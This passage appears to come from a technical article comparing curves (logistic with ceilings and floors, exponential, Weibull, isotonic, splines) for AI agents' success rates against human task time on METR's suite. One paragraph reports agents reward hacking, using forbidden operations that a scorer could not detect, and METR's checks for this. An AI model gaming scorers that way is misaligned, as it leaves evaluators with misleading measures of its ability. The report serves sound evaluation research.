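Barry also tried a curve with a ceiling, multiplying the ordinary logistic prediction by 0.995. This is the four-parameter curve with $c = 0$ and $d = 0.995$. The 0.995 came from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Barry used the lower failure rate and said the choice "was not carefully considered".

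With a ceiling, a failure on an easy task is no longer so surprising. Its log loss can't exceed $-\ln 0.005$, or 5.3. Its pull on the slope shrinks to

$$\frac{d\,p(1-p)}{1-dp}\,\ln(h/t),$$

where $p$ is the logistic prediction before multiplying by $d$. Here is the pull of one failure for the agent with the eight-hour horizon.

| Human time of the failed task | No ceiling | Ceiling 0.995 | Ceiling 0.95 |
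|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 minute | 6.1 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 15 minutes | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 1 hour | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A ceiling of 0.995 almost removes the influence of failures on tasks that take a few seconds, but it hardly changes the influence of failures on 15-minute tasks. The ceiling is therefore less useful if most of the troublesome failures are on tasks that take several minutes.

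Failures on tasks of one to 15 minutes are a likelier cause of the flattened success curves than failures on the SWAA tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less. Barry found that dropping all the SWAA tasks changed the horizons by under 10%. The change should have been bigger if failures on those tasks were flattening the curves.

Barry also combined the ceiling with a model in which repeated attempts at a task share a success rate that varies around the predicted one. Repeated failures on one task therefore count for less, because they are partly the same evidence. On held-out tasks, the simple ceiling did about as well as the ordinary logistic curve. The Cauchy curve also makes failures on easy tasks less surprising, but it does so by changing the shape of the whole curve.

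### Why success might stop short of 100%

The most obvious reason for a ceiling is carelessness. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4o was asked to find the tallest building in the world in 1972, but looked for the tallest one completed that year. They also found that o1 had given up too early in 16 of the 32 failed runs they sampled, often submitting an answer without checking it. An agent could make either mistake on a short task or a long one. But the sample wasn't restricted to short tasks, so it doesn't show how often o1 made such mistakes on easy ones.

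Models rarely fail the shortest tasks. Kwa and colleagues report average SWAA scores of 98% for GPT-4o and the first GPT-4, and 100% after rounding for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A score that rounds to 100% means at most one failure in 200, which is consistent with Barry's ceiling but not with one of 0.95. The ordinary curve can account for the GPT-4 score without a ceiling. With GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes and a slope of 0.81, it predicts about 97% on a five-second task.

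The test can also be at fault. An environment might crash, or a scorer might reject a correct solution that its author hadn't thought of. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. The typical reasons it gave were confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that agents could easily cheat on. These 55 tasks were almost a third of the original suite, though METR doesn't say how many had caused good work to fail.

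METR had some protection against impossible tasks from the start. Kwa and colleagues report that, for every task in the original suite, at least one person had succeeded, counting attempts by METR's own staff. They also dropped five draft SWAA questions that more than one person got wrong. These checks show that a task is possible, but a scorer might still reject an unusual solution, or a vague instruction might mislead an agent more often than a person.

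METR also tries to catch faults while testing an agent, first by running it on a small development set to find spurious failures. According to its results page, METR often has to restart runs during the main test because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It then checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, meaning enough text to work with. These checks should raise the ceiling, since without them some runs would fail for reasons that had little to do with the agent's ability.

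Errors in human times can also make it look as if there is a ceiling. One of METR's internal software tasks required simple comments in ten Python files. The people who maintained the code did it in under five minutes, and the agents failed it in about 30 runs. The maintainers' time makes these failures look like slips on an easy task, but an outside contractor needed 93 minutes, which makes them much less surprising. METR's suite uses times from people new to the project partly to avoid this problem, but failures on a task with too short a human time would still look like slips.

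### Why success might stay above zero

Guessing is the classic reason for a floor, and it matters for the oldest systems in METR's data. GPT-2 answered 40% of the SWAA questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 65%. If every question had four options and GPT-2 guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it would have known 20% of the answers, since $(0.40-0.25)/0.75 = 0.20$. Some SWAA questions aren't multiple choice, so the real figure would be between 20% and 40%.

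A floor of 0.25 would change GPT-2's horizon considerably. The formula would make the 50% horizon $2^{1/\beta}$ times $h$, the human time at which GPT-2 had an even chance of knowing the answer. With GPT-2's slope of 0.71, that is about 2.6 times $h$. This matters little for the overall trend. Kwa wrote in the January note that it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because horizons have grown so much since then.

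Guessing doesn't justify a floor for the whole curve either. The floor describes success on the longest tasks, but the multiple-choice questions are all among the shortest. In an eight-hour GPU programming task, an agent has no list of answers to guess from. A model with guessing should therefore set $c$ to about 0.25 for the four-option multiple-choice questions and near zero for other tasks, as Birnbaum's version allows.

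Results from weaker agents suggest that the floor on longer tasks is near zero. GPT-3 passed none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 passed about 1%. GPT-4o passed none of the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, while the ordinary curve, with a 50% horizon of 9.2 minutes and a slope of 0.82, predicts a success rate of about 4%. There were only seven of these tasks, so the difference may be chance, but it isn't evidence for a floor above zero.

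Stronger agents could have a higher floor because they are better at finding weaknesses in a scorer. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks, where an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work. One RE-Bench task asks for a language model built without certain standard operations. Agents sometimes used those operations indirectly, and the scorer could not detect it. Kwa and colleagues judged that this had no meaningful effect on their results. GPT-3's failures don't show how often a newer agent might succeed this way, since GPT-3 probably lacked the skill to cheat.

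METR now checks runs for reward hacking using keyword searches, AI systems and human readers. Several people review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. If they catch most of the cheating, the rest will have little effect on the fitted curve. The remaining risk is greatest on long tasks, where an agent has few honest successes, so even a few undetected hacks would make up a large share of its passes.

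A lenient scorer could have the same effect without any cheating. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of scoring tasks pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose to nearly two hours, about twice the usual estimate. Longer tasks more often have continuous scores, so partial credit helps most where full success is rare. METR avoids this by setting its pass marks at human performance, but this works only if each mark is high enough that mediocre work doesn't pass.

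### Finding the asymptotes in the data

A floor or ceiling is hard to estimate without results from tasks where the success rate is close to it. At 30 hours, the ordinary curve gives the agent with the eight-hour horizon a 25.8% chance of success. Adding a 2% floor without changing the curve's other parameters raises this to 27.3%. Detecting this difference would take several thousand independent attempts, far more than TH1.1's few long tasks can provide. The floor is therefore almost entirely an assumption for the strongest agents.

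The ceiling is easier to observe than the floor because the suite has many short tasks, but a few hundred runs on trivial questions are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true ceiling is 0.995, estimating it to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 3,200 independent attempts. Running each SWAA question eight times gives only 528 attempts, which are not independent.

A lower ceiling can also look much like a shallower slope. A curve with a ceiling of 0.95, no floor and a slope of 0.91 has the same 50% and 80% horizons, 480 and 85 minutes, as the ordinary curve with a slope of 0.8. The two curves differ by less than two percentage points between one hour and 30 hours, but they separate on short tasks. At one minute, the success rate is 94.7% on the curve with the lower ceiling and 99.3% on the ordinary curve. A fit that estimates both the ceiling and the slope therefore relies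 heavily on the easiest tasks, which are least like the work that a long horizon is supposed to describe.

No single ceiling fits the results if an agent passes nearly all the SWAA questions but unexpectedly fails several easy tasks of five or ten minutes. A ceiling high enough to match the SWAA results predicts too few failures on the longer tasks, and a lower one predicts too many on SWAA. Tasks of five or ten minutes also fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found a departure from the straight line, so a curve that bends in the middle may describe these results better than one with a lower ceiling.

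It also matters whether failures on easy tasks come from the agent or from the tasks. An agent that attempts each easy task six times could average 95% success for either reason. If it slips at random on 5% of runs, it will pass all six attempts on 74% of the tasks and have mixed results on nearly all the others. If 5% of the tasks are faulty and impossible to complete, it will pass every attempt on 95% of them and fail every attempt on the rest. The ceiling is 0.95 in both cases, but a more careful agent would raise it only in the first.

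Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail, so the results as a whole look more like the second case. This pattern suggests that failures depend on the task much more than random slips would. It doesn't show that the tasks are broken, because an agent may always fail a sound task if it lacks a particular skill. If there are a few tasks that no agent can pass, it is better to repair them, remove them or set a separate ceiling for each task than to adjust every agent's curve.

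None of the main analyses estimates both a ceiling and a floor from horizon data. Kwa and colleagues set the guessing parameter to zero, Barry fixed the ceiling and left out the floor, and none of the four specifications that Nguyen and Fithian compare has either one. Part of the reason, according to Kwa's January note, is that the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Giving each of 26 agents its own ceiling and floor would raise the number of parameters from 52 to 104. Sharing one ceiling and one floor among all the agents would add only two, but it would assume that every agent is equally careless and equally good at exploiting scorers.

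One person informally tried a full four-parameter fit in an online discussion of METR's data. Without the SWAA tasks, which are the shortest, the estimated ceiling was 0.7, and the person thought the curve looked terrible. With them, the ceiling was slightly above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The floor was slightly below zero both times. This was a quick exercise that its author had barely checked, but the results are what we would expect from a curve with more free parameters than the data can support. Because the estimated ceiling depends so much on whether the shortest tasks are included, it is not yet a useful measure of an agent's reliability.

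## The case for an asymmetric survival curve

A ceiling or a floor changes where a success curve levels off, but the curve between them stays symmetric in log time. Survival analysis, which statisticians use to study how long patients live and how long machines run before they break down, offers curves that are asymmetric throughout. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate of failure at a given moment, given no failure so far. For an AI agent, time is measured by how long a person would take to do the same work, so the hazard at 40 minutes is the agent's rate of failure at the point a person would reach after 40 minutes.

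### A half-life for agents

The simplest survival curve has a hazard that never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this curve describes agents about as well as METR's does, and gave a reason why it might. Suppose a task is a chain of $N$ steps, the agent passes each one with probability $q$ regardless of how the others went, and failing any step fails the whole task. The chance of success is then $q^N$. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time $t$, this becomes

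$$p = e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant hazard. Success reaches 50% when $t = \ln 2/\lambda$. Calling that time $h$, as before, gives

$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon is now a half-life. An agent with an eight-hour half-life succeeds on 25% of 16-hour tasks and 12.5% of 24-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

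The steps don't have to be equally long. Under a constant hazard, one 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks.

Solving for the horizon at success rate $p$ gives

$$t_p = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{p},$$

so the 80% horizon is $\log_2 1.25 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon. For a logistic curve with a slope of 1, which Hilton's contest argument predicts, the ratio is 0.25. Kwa and colleagues had estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data.

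The ratios for the other agents in the original study make that reading less plausible. They run from 0.17 to 0.25, all below 0.322. A logistic curve with a ratio of 0.322 would need a slope of 1.22, and all 14 slopes Hilton obtained for AI systems are lower. Errors in human times explain part of the gap, but the exponential curve looked too steep for METR's data from the start.

Ord's own evidence was a chart of six agents, with a fitted exponential curve drawn over each of METR's logistic curves. The exponential fitted some agents better than the logistic and others worse, and did about as well overall with one parameter instead of two. Ord concluded that the exponential should be the default until someone ran a formal comparison.

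Ord also pointed out that people are an exception. Those who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%. People therefore depart from a constant hazard far more than Ord's figures imply. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may mix people of different abilities, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

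### The Weibull curve

The usual next step in survival analysis is to let the hazard rise or fall steadily. The Weibull curve does this with one more parameter:

$$p = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

The scale $s$ is the human time at which success has dropped to $1/e$, or about 37%. The shape $k$ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard at time $t$ is

$$\frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1},$$

which is constant when $k = 1$, falls with time when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. Worn machine parts have a $k$ above 1, because they become likelier to break as they age. A $k$ below 1 describes things that tend to fail early or not at all.

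Written with the 50% horizon, the curve is $p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$, and the horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/k}.$$

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore $0.322^{1/k}$. Kwa and colleagues found ratios from 0.17 to 0.25, which correspond to values of $k$ between about 0.63 and 0.82.

Taking logarithms twice turns the Weibull curve into a straight line:

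$$\ln(-\ln p) = k\ln t - k\ln s.$$

The left-hand side is the complementary log-log of the chance of failure, $1-p$, so the Weibull curve differs from the logistic and the probit only in its link function. The logistic curve is symmetric because swapping success and failure only changes the sign of the logit. The complementary log-log lacks this symmetry, so applying it to success instead of failure would give the mirror image of the Weibull curve.

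On very short tasks, the Weibull curve's failure rate is close to $(t/s)^k$, so it approaches certain success slowly, with each halving of human time dividing the failure rate by about $2^k$. On long tasks, each doubling of human time raises the success rate to the power $2^k$, so the success rate soon falls close to zero. The logistic curve approaches both limits at the same moderate pace. If we draw both curves through the same 50% and 80% horizons, the Weibull gives somewhat more failures on easy tasks and far fewer successes on very long ones. For the agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of 85 minutes, the matching Weibull curve has a $k$ of 0.65. At 167 working hours, it gives a success rate of 0.6%, compared with the logistic curve's 8%.

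### Hamilton's refit

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton made the comparison that Ord had asked for, using a more flexible survival curve. Hamilton started from a puzzle in biology. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether more capable agents are similarly resilient on long tasks, and doubted that their hazard was constant because constant hazards are rare.

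Using METR's published runs for leading AI systems and for people, Hamilton fitted a logistic and a Weibull curve to each, and estimated the uncertainty in $k$ by repeatedly resampling the runs and refitting. Resampling whole tasks instead gave similar results. As a check, Hamilton fitted all the agents in one hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the other agents' data also inform each agent's estimate.

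Every estimate of $k$ was below 1, with values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents. More capable agents had a longer scale $s$, but $k$ showed no clear trend with capability. When METR released new data, Hamilton repeated the analysis and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached a scale similar to the human one, while people still had the lower $k$.

The human estimate of $k = 0.37$ fits the figures that had puzzled Ord. A Weibull curve with that $k$ and a 50% success rate at an hour and a half gives 22% at 12 hours. But humans could have a low $k$ without being especially good at recovering from errors. METR's participants often gave up early, and failures that have little to do with task length flatten the success curve, which lowers $k$.

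To decide between the Weibull and the logistic, Hamilton used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC} = m\ln n - 2\ln L,$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting curve. A lower value is better, and the first term penalizes extra parameters. The Weibull came out ahead for seven agents and the logistic for the other seven. In the hierarchical model, the BIC slightly favoured the logistic.

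Both curves have two parameters, so the BIC penalty is the same for each, and the better score goes to the curve that makes the agent's results more probable. The split of seven to seven means that neither curve does so consistently. The BIC is also calculated on the data used to fit the curves. METR later compared the two on held-out task families and found that the Weibull curve predicted about as well as most of the logistic versions.

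The logistic curve with a single slope for all agents did better than either, but METR did not compare it with a Weibull curve with a single $k$, which would be a fairer test. Hamilton's values of $k$ hardly changed as agents improved, so sharing one value might help the Weibull as much as sharing a slope helped the logistic.

### Ord's change of mind

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord explains that he gave up the constant hazard because, in Hamilton's results, $k$ was statistically significantly below 1 for every agent. If the true value were 1, the estimates should have fallen on both sides of it. A better fit would not have been enough, because the exponential curve is a Weibull curve with $k$ fixed at 1, so freeing $k$ can only improve the fit.

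That is a good argument against an exponential success curve on METR's tasks, but a weaker one about what happens during a task. The agents all attempted the same suite, so anything in it that flattens one agent's curve will tend to flatten the others too. Ord (2025) had already warned in a footnote that mixing easier and harder tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success curves of this kind cannot rule that out.

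Ord put the typical $k$ for agents at about 0.6. People would then do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones. A low $k$ is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

Ord had predicted that Claude Opus 4.5's $k$ would be closer to the human value, because the agent had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. METR's TH1.0 horizons support this prediction, since a Weibull curve through them would have a $k$ of about 0.48, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Hamilton's estimate of $k$ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suggested that there might be too little data on any single agent to say much about the shape of its success curve.

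Ord acknowledged that, of the two-parameter curves, the logistic fitted slightly better, but still leaned towards the Weibull as "more plausible ex ante". The difference in fit was small enough that a modest prior preference could reasonably outweigh it. The preference comes from treating a task as something an agent has to survive, a setting in which the Weibull is the standard generalization of the exponential curve. A falling hazard is no reason to prefer the Weibull, because the log-logistic curve is also used in survival analysis and its hazard falls throughout whenever its slope is 1 or less, as it is for most agents. Ord held the preference loosely, and thought the more important lesson was that nobody knows which curve is right, so horizons at 99% success are deeply uncertain.

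### Exponential decay on Project Euler

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried exponential and logistic curves on tasks outside METR's suite. Project Euler is a website of mathematics problems, each with a single numerical answer that participants find by combining a mathematical idea with a computer program. The data cover 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by 26 configurations, each an AI system at a particular effort setting, sometimes with extra software that lets it split up the problem or retry.

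The site records how long after a problem's publication each person first submitted the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time, since slower solvers may have started late. To test exponential decay, they sorted each configuration's problems by human time into six groups of equal size and calculated the success rate in each. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, forcing it through 100% success at zero time. They fitted the logistic curves to the individual problems, much as METR does.

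The exponential line fitted the grouped data well for most configurations. Among the 22 configurations with enough problems, the median $R^2$, the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.92. $R^2$ reached 0.994 for GPT-5.4 but was only 0.47 for GPT-5.1. When Holmes and Schmitt did not fix the line's starting point, it began between 85% and 115% for 18 of the 22, close to the 100% that exponential decay requires. The half-lives were also similar to the logistic 50% horizons, as in the examples below. The last column is calculated from the study's logistic fits.

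| Configuration | Half-life | Logistic 50% horizon | Logistic 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 4.07 hours | 4.28 hours | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.95 hours | 3.38 hours | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.23 hours | 2.57 hours | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1.51 hours | 1.82 hours | 0.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.68 hours | 0.72 hours | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.81 hours | 0.56 hours | 0.41 |

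Holmes and Schmitt regard this as mild support for exponential decay. They did not directly test which curve fits better, and a high $R^2$ is easy to get with only six points. With seven or eight groups instead of six, the $R^2$ for GPT-5.4 dropped to between 0.85 and 0.89. They also left out any group in which a configuration solved nothing, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Leaving out these groups favours the exponential curve, since a steeper curve would predict complete failures on the hardest problems.

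The last column of the table suggests that the true curves are steeper. Exponential decay implies a ratio of 0.32. GPT-5.4 matches it, but the other five configurations have ratios between 0.38 and 0.57, which correspond to Weibull curves with $k$ above 1 and suggest a rising hazard. On METR's tasks, the same kind of analysis gave ratios below 0.32 and $k$ below 1, suggesting a falling hazard.

The shape also depends on how one measures human time, so $k$ is not a fixed trait of an agent. Basing human time on the 50 fastest solvers instead of the five fastest lowers GPT-5.4's ratio from 0.32 to 0.16, and the implied $k$ from about 1 to about 0.6.

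Holmes and Schmitt point out that Project Euler problems are also an odd example of a chain of steps. Solving one often depends on finding a single good idea, after which not much can go wrong. If success still declines roughly exponentially on these problems, the decline may have little to do with long chains.

### Recovering from mistakes

Ord took the exponential fit as a hint that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The chain-of-steps model assumes no recovery. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same derivation and states its assumptions that accuracy per step is constant, the steps are independent, and the AI system never corrects itself. Its experiments show that accuracy per step is not constant over long tasks, and that language models may correct their mistakes.

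Agents often recover from their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked each error in 1,259 recorded runs and noted whether the agent later corrected it without help. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and from 32.8% in web tasks. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

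An agent can recover from one error and still fail the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs and found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test alerts a programming agent to errors it has missed.

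The same study contradicts the assumption that steps fail independently. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Because mistakes cluster, multiplying average step accuracies together misestimates the success rate for a whole task. At 99% accuracy per step, this method predicts a success rate below 50% after 69 steps, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats that figure only as a baseline, because recovery and clustering can move the true rate well above or below it.

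None of this rules out an exponential success curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, the hazard among surviving runs settles at 3% per step. If a contaminated run also has a 30% chance of becoming clean, the hazard settles at about 0.4%. Success on long tasks declines exponentially in both cases, but much more slowly with recovery. So even a perfect exponential fit would not have shown that agents are bad at recovering, because agents that recover at a steady rate also produce an exponential curve.

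Exponential decay, which assumes a constant hazard, has also had mixed results outside METR's suite. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten AI systems on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks, so exponential decay predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model solved only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes the steeper drop to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made it. Yet the average success rate of the ten systems rose from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on very long ones, where exponential decay predicts a further fall.

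### Equal fit in the middle

For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, the logistic and the matching Weibull curve differ by at most about one percentage point on tasks of up to eight hours. They diverge on longer tasks, and at 30 hours the logistic gives a success rate of 26% and the Weibull 19%. Reliably telling those rates apart would take more than 300 independent attempts at 30-hour tasks, far more than TH1.1 can supply.

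Scores on held-out tasks can't make up for this, because they average over the whole suite. If the Weibull curve were exactly right, using the logistic curve instead would raise the expected log loss by about 0.012 on a 30-hour task and by less than 0.002 on any task of up to eight hours. With a couple of hundred tasks, most of them short, chance differences between tasks would be much larger than that gap. We should therefore expect the curves to tie on the BIC or on held-out error whichever is closer to the truth, and a tie is almost no evidence about month-long tasks.

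The two curves are no easier to tell apart on short tasks. On one-minute tasks, the logistic curve gives this agent a failure rate of 0.7% and the Weibull 1.2%, a difference that would take more than 2,000 independent attempts to detect. For failure rates around one in 10,000, Hamilton estimated that at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would be needed. Such an experiment is feasible, since easy tasks are cheap to write and run. But a ceiling could also cause an excess of failures on easy tasks, so the excess would not by itself favour the Weibull. Hamilton also warned that short and long tasks may differ in kind, in which case even a precise measurement of one tail would reveal little about the other.

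## The case for letting the data draw the curve

The logistic, Cauchy and Weibull curves each have a fixed formula with a few parameters to fit to the data. More flexible methods assume little more than that the curve is smooth, or that success never rises with task length. They can reveal bends that a fixed formula leaves out, but they need more data, and a suite of 228 tasks barely provides enough. METR tried several of these methods on one agent at a time. Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a single flexible curve to all agents together, and it predicted held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic did.

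### Averages and local lines

A rolling average is the simplest flexible method. To estimate an agent's success rate at one hour, METR averaged its results on all tasks within a factor of two, from 30 minutes to two hours. Repeating this at every length produces a curve. The method doesn't require the curve to fall as tasks get longer, so if an agent happens to do well on a few two-hour tasks, the average rises there. The average is also biased at the ends of the suite. At 30 hours, the window contains almost only shorter tasks, which are mostly easier, so the estimate is too high.

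Local linear regression, often called LOESS, reduces this bias by fitting a sloping line within each window. The estimate is the height of the line at the length in question. METR's version used the nearest half of the data for each estimate and gave more weight to closer tasks, using the tricube formula

$$w = \left(1-(d/D)^3\right)^3,$$

where $d$ is a task's distance from the length in question and $D$ is the distance to the edge of the window. A task halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and a task nine-tenths of the way there gets 0.02.

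LOESS fits local lines that can slope upwards, so its curve can rise with task length. The curve may also never cross 50%, which leaves no horizon to report. This happened with some of the curves for Claude Opus 4.6 when METR added artificial noise to the task lengths to study errors in human times. But on held-out task families, LOESS predicted about as well as the ordinary logistic curve.

### Pooling until nothing rises

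Isotonic regression finds the curve closest to the data among all those in which success never rises as tasks get longer. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) describes for a decreasing sequence. The algorithm moves from left to right until it reaches a value higher than the one before it, then replaces both with their average. If that average is higher than the value before the pair, the algorithm includes that value in the average too, and continues backwards until no rise remains. It then resumes moving right.

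Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of attempts at tasks of five lengths, and its success rates, from shortest to longest, are 95%, 60%, 48%, 78% and 20%. The first rise is from 48% to 78%, so we replace both with their average, 63%. That is higher than the 60% before it, so we average all three original rates, which gives 62%. The sequence is now 95%, 62%, 62%, 62% and 20%, and the algorithm stops because no rises remain. If the numbers of attempts were unequal, we would weight each rate by its number of attempts when averaging.

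The table compares this result with a rolling average, which here averages each group with its immediate neighbours, and with a two-parameter logistic fit.

| Human time | Observed | Rolling average | Isotonic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% | 77.5% | 95% | 84.6% |
| 4 minutes | 60% | 67.7% | 62% | 74.8% |
| 15 minutes | 48% | 62.0% | 62% | 62.2% |
| 1 hour | 78% | 48.7% | 62% | 47.0% |
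| 4 hours | 20% | 49.0% | 20% | 32.4% |

The observed rates cross 50% three times, and the rolling average rises slightly at the end. Joining the isotonic points with straight lines in log time gives a 50% horizon of 89 minutes, while the logistic curve gives 46 minutes. One participant in an online discussion of METR's data suggested setting the horizon at the first bar in a chart that falls below 50%. That rule would give 15 minutes here, although the agent passes 78% of the one-hour tasks.

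Another problem with bar charts is that someone has to choose the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the accuracy of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three plots looked very different. They recommend isotonic regression because it sets the bins automatically, as the flat sections of the fit, and has no settings to adjust. The pooled rates in those bins minimize both squared error and log loss, so there is no need to choose between the two scores.

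However, those flat sections make time horizons ambiguous and sensitive to noise. In the example, any length from four minutes to an hour could be called the 62% horizon. If the three middle groups had averaged 51%, the 50% horizon would be 63 minutes, but if they had averaged 49%, it would be 3.9 minutes. A difference of two percentage points, which is well within the noise for most agents, would change the horizon sixteenfold.

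When human times vary continuously, the error of isotonic regression also shrinks more slowly than that of a logistic fit, with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. METR's usual method for confidence intervals would not work either. It uses the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamples of the data, and *Generative modeling for the bootstrap* (2026) notes that the standard bootstrap fails for isotonic regression.

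In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, the independent analyst Gulyas (2026) fitted isotonic and logistic curves to METR's data on 18 agents and compared them by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a fifth of the data at a time. The isotonic fit had a lower Brier score (0.1115 against 0.1212) and a lower log loss (0.368 against 0.376). To deal with the bootstrap problem, Gulyas drew resamples of size $n^{2/3}$ rather than the usual $n$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

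These scores only weakly support isotonic curves. Gulyas does not report keeping task families together when splitting the data. If near-copies of the held-out tasks stayed in the training set, they would help a flexible curve more than a rigid one. METR did hold out whole families, and isotonic regression was not among the methods it listed as doing about as well as the logistic. Gulyas's isotonic horizons were also more scattered around a steady exponential trend, which explained 85% of the variation in the 50% horizons, compared with 92% for the logistic ones.

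### Monotone splines

A spline avoids the sudden steps of an isotonic fit. It is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at chosen points called knots. An ordinary spline can both rise and fall. To prevent this, we can build it from I-splines, which are smooth functions that each rise from 0 to 1 without falling. A sum of positive multiples of I-splines never falls, so its negative never rises.

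Meyer (2008), in *Inference using shape-restricted regression splines*, explains that this constraint rules out peaks and valleys, though rounded steps can remain. It also makes the fit much less sensitive to the number and position of the knots, the usual weakness of splines. In one simulation, Meyer estimated an S-shaped curve from 200 noisy observations. The typical error was 0.16 for a monotone spline with four interior knots and 0.27 for isotonic regression. With only two interior knots, the spline was too stiff to follow the steep middle of the curve, and its error was 0.26, barely better than isotonic regression.

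Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's January note that a monotone spline with a logit link would be better than the two-parameter logistic. With that link, the logistic curve is the special case in which the spline is a straight line. Besides the shortage of tasks, Kwa gave three reasons why METR hadn't used a spline. The 80% horizon, which would benefit most, had been something of an afterthought. METR wanted a method people could easily understand. And its full analysis involves about 300,000 logistic fits, so a slower method would be a burden.

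### One spline for every agent

Nguyen and Fithian deal with the shortage of data by giving all 26 agents the same spline. Their Model 1 is

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of agent $j$, $\beta$ is a slope common to all agents, and $f$ is a monotone spline with four interior knots. If $f(x) = x$, this is the shared-slope logistic, their baseline. Stretching $f$ and shrinking $\beta$ by the same factor would change nothing, so they fix $f$ to equal log human time at the shortest and longest tasks in the suite. Between those two points, the data decide how it bends.

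The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI agents. An agent has an even chance of success when $\beta f(\log_2 t)$ equals its ability, so its 50% horizon is

$$h_j = 2^{\,f^{-1}(\alpha_j/\beta)}.$$

METR had also fitted monotone splines, but a separate one for each agent, and these did not beat the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each agent had its own spline. An agent with an eight-hour horizon passes nearly every task of a minute or less, so its results reveal little about whether one-minute tasks are harder than ten-second ones. GPT-3 fails nearly every long task, so its results don't help to compare one-hour and eight-hour tasks. Each agent's results are informative over only part of the range of task lengths, but together they cover most of it because the agents' horizons run from seconds to hours. A shared spline adds only a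 handful of parameters to the baseline's 27.

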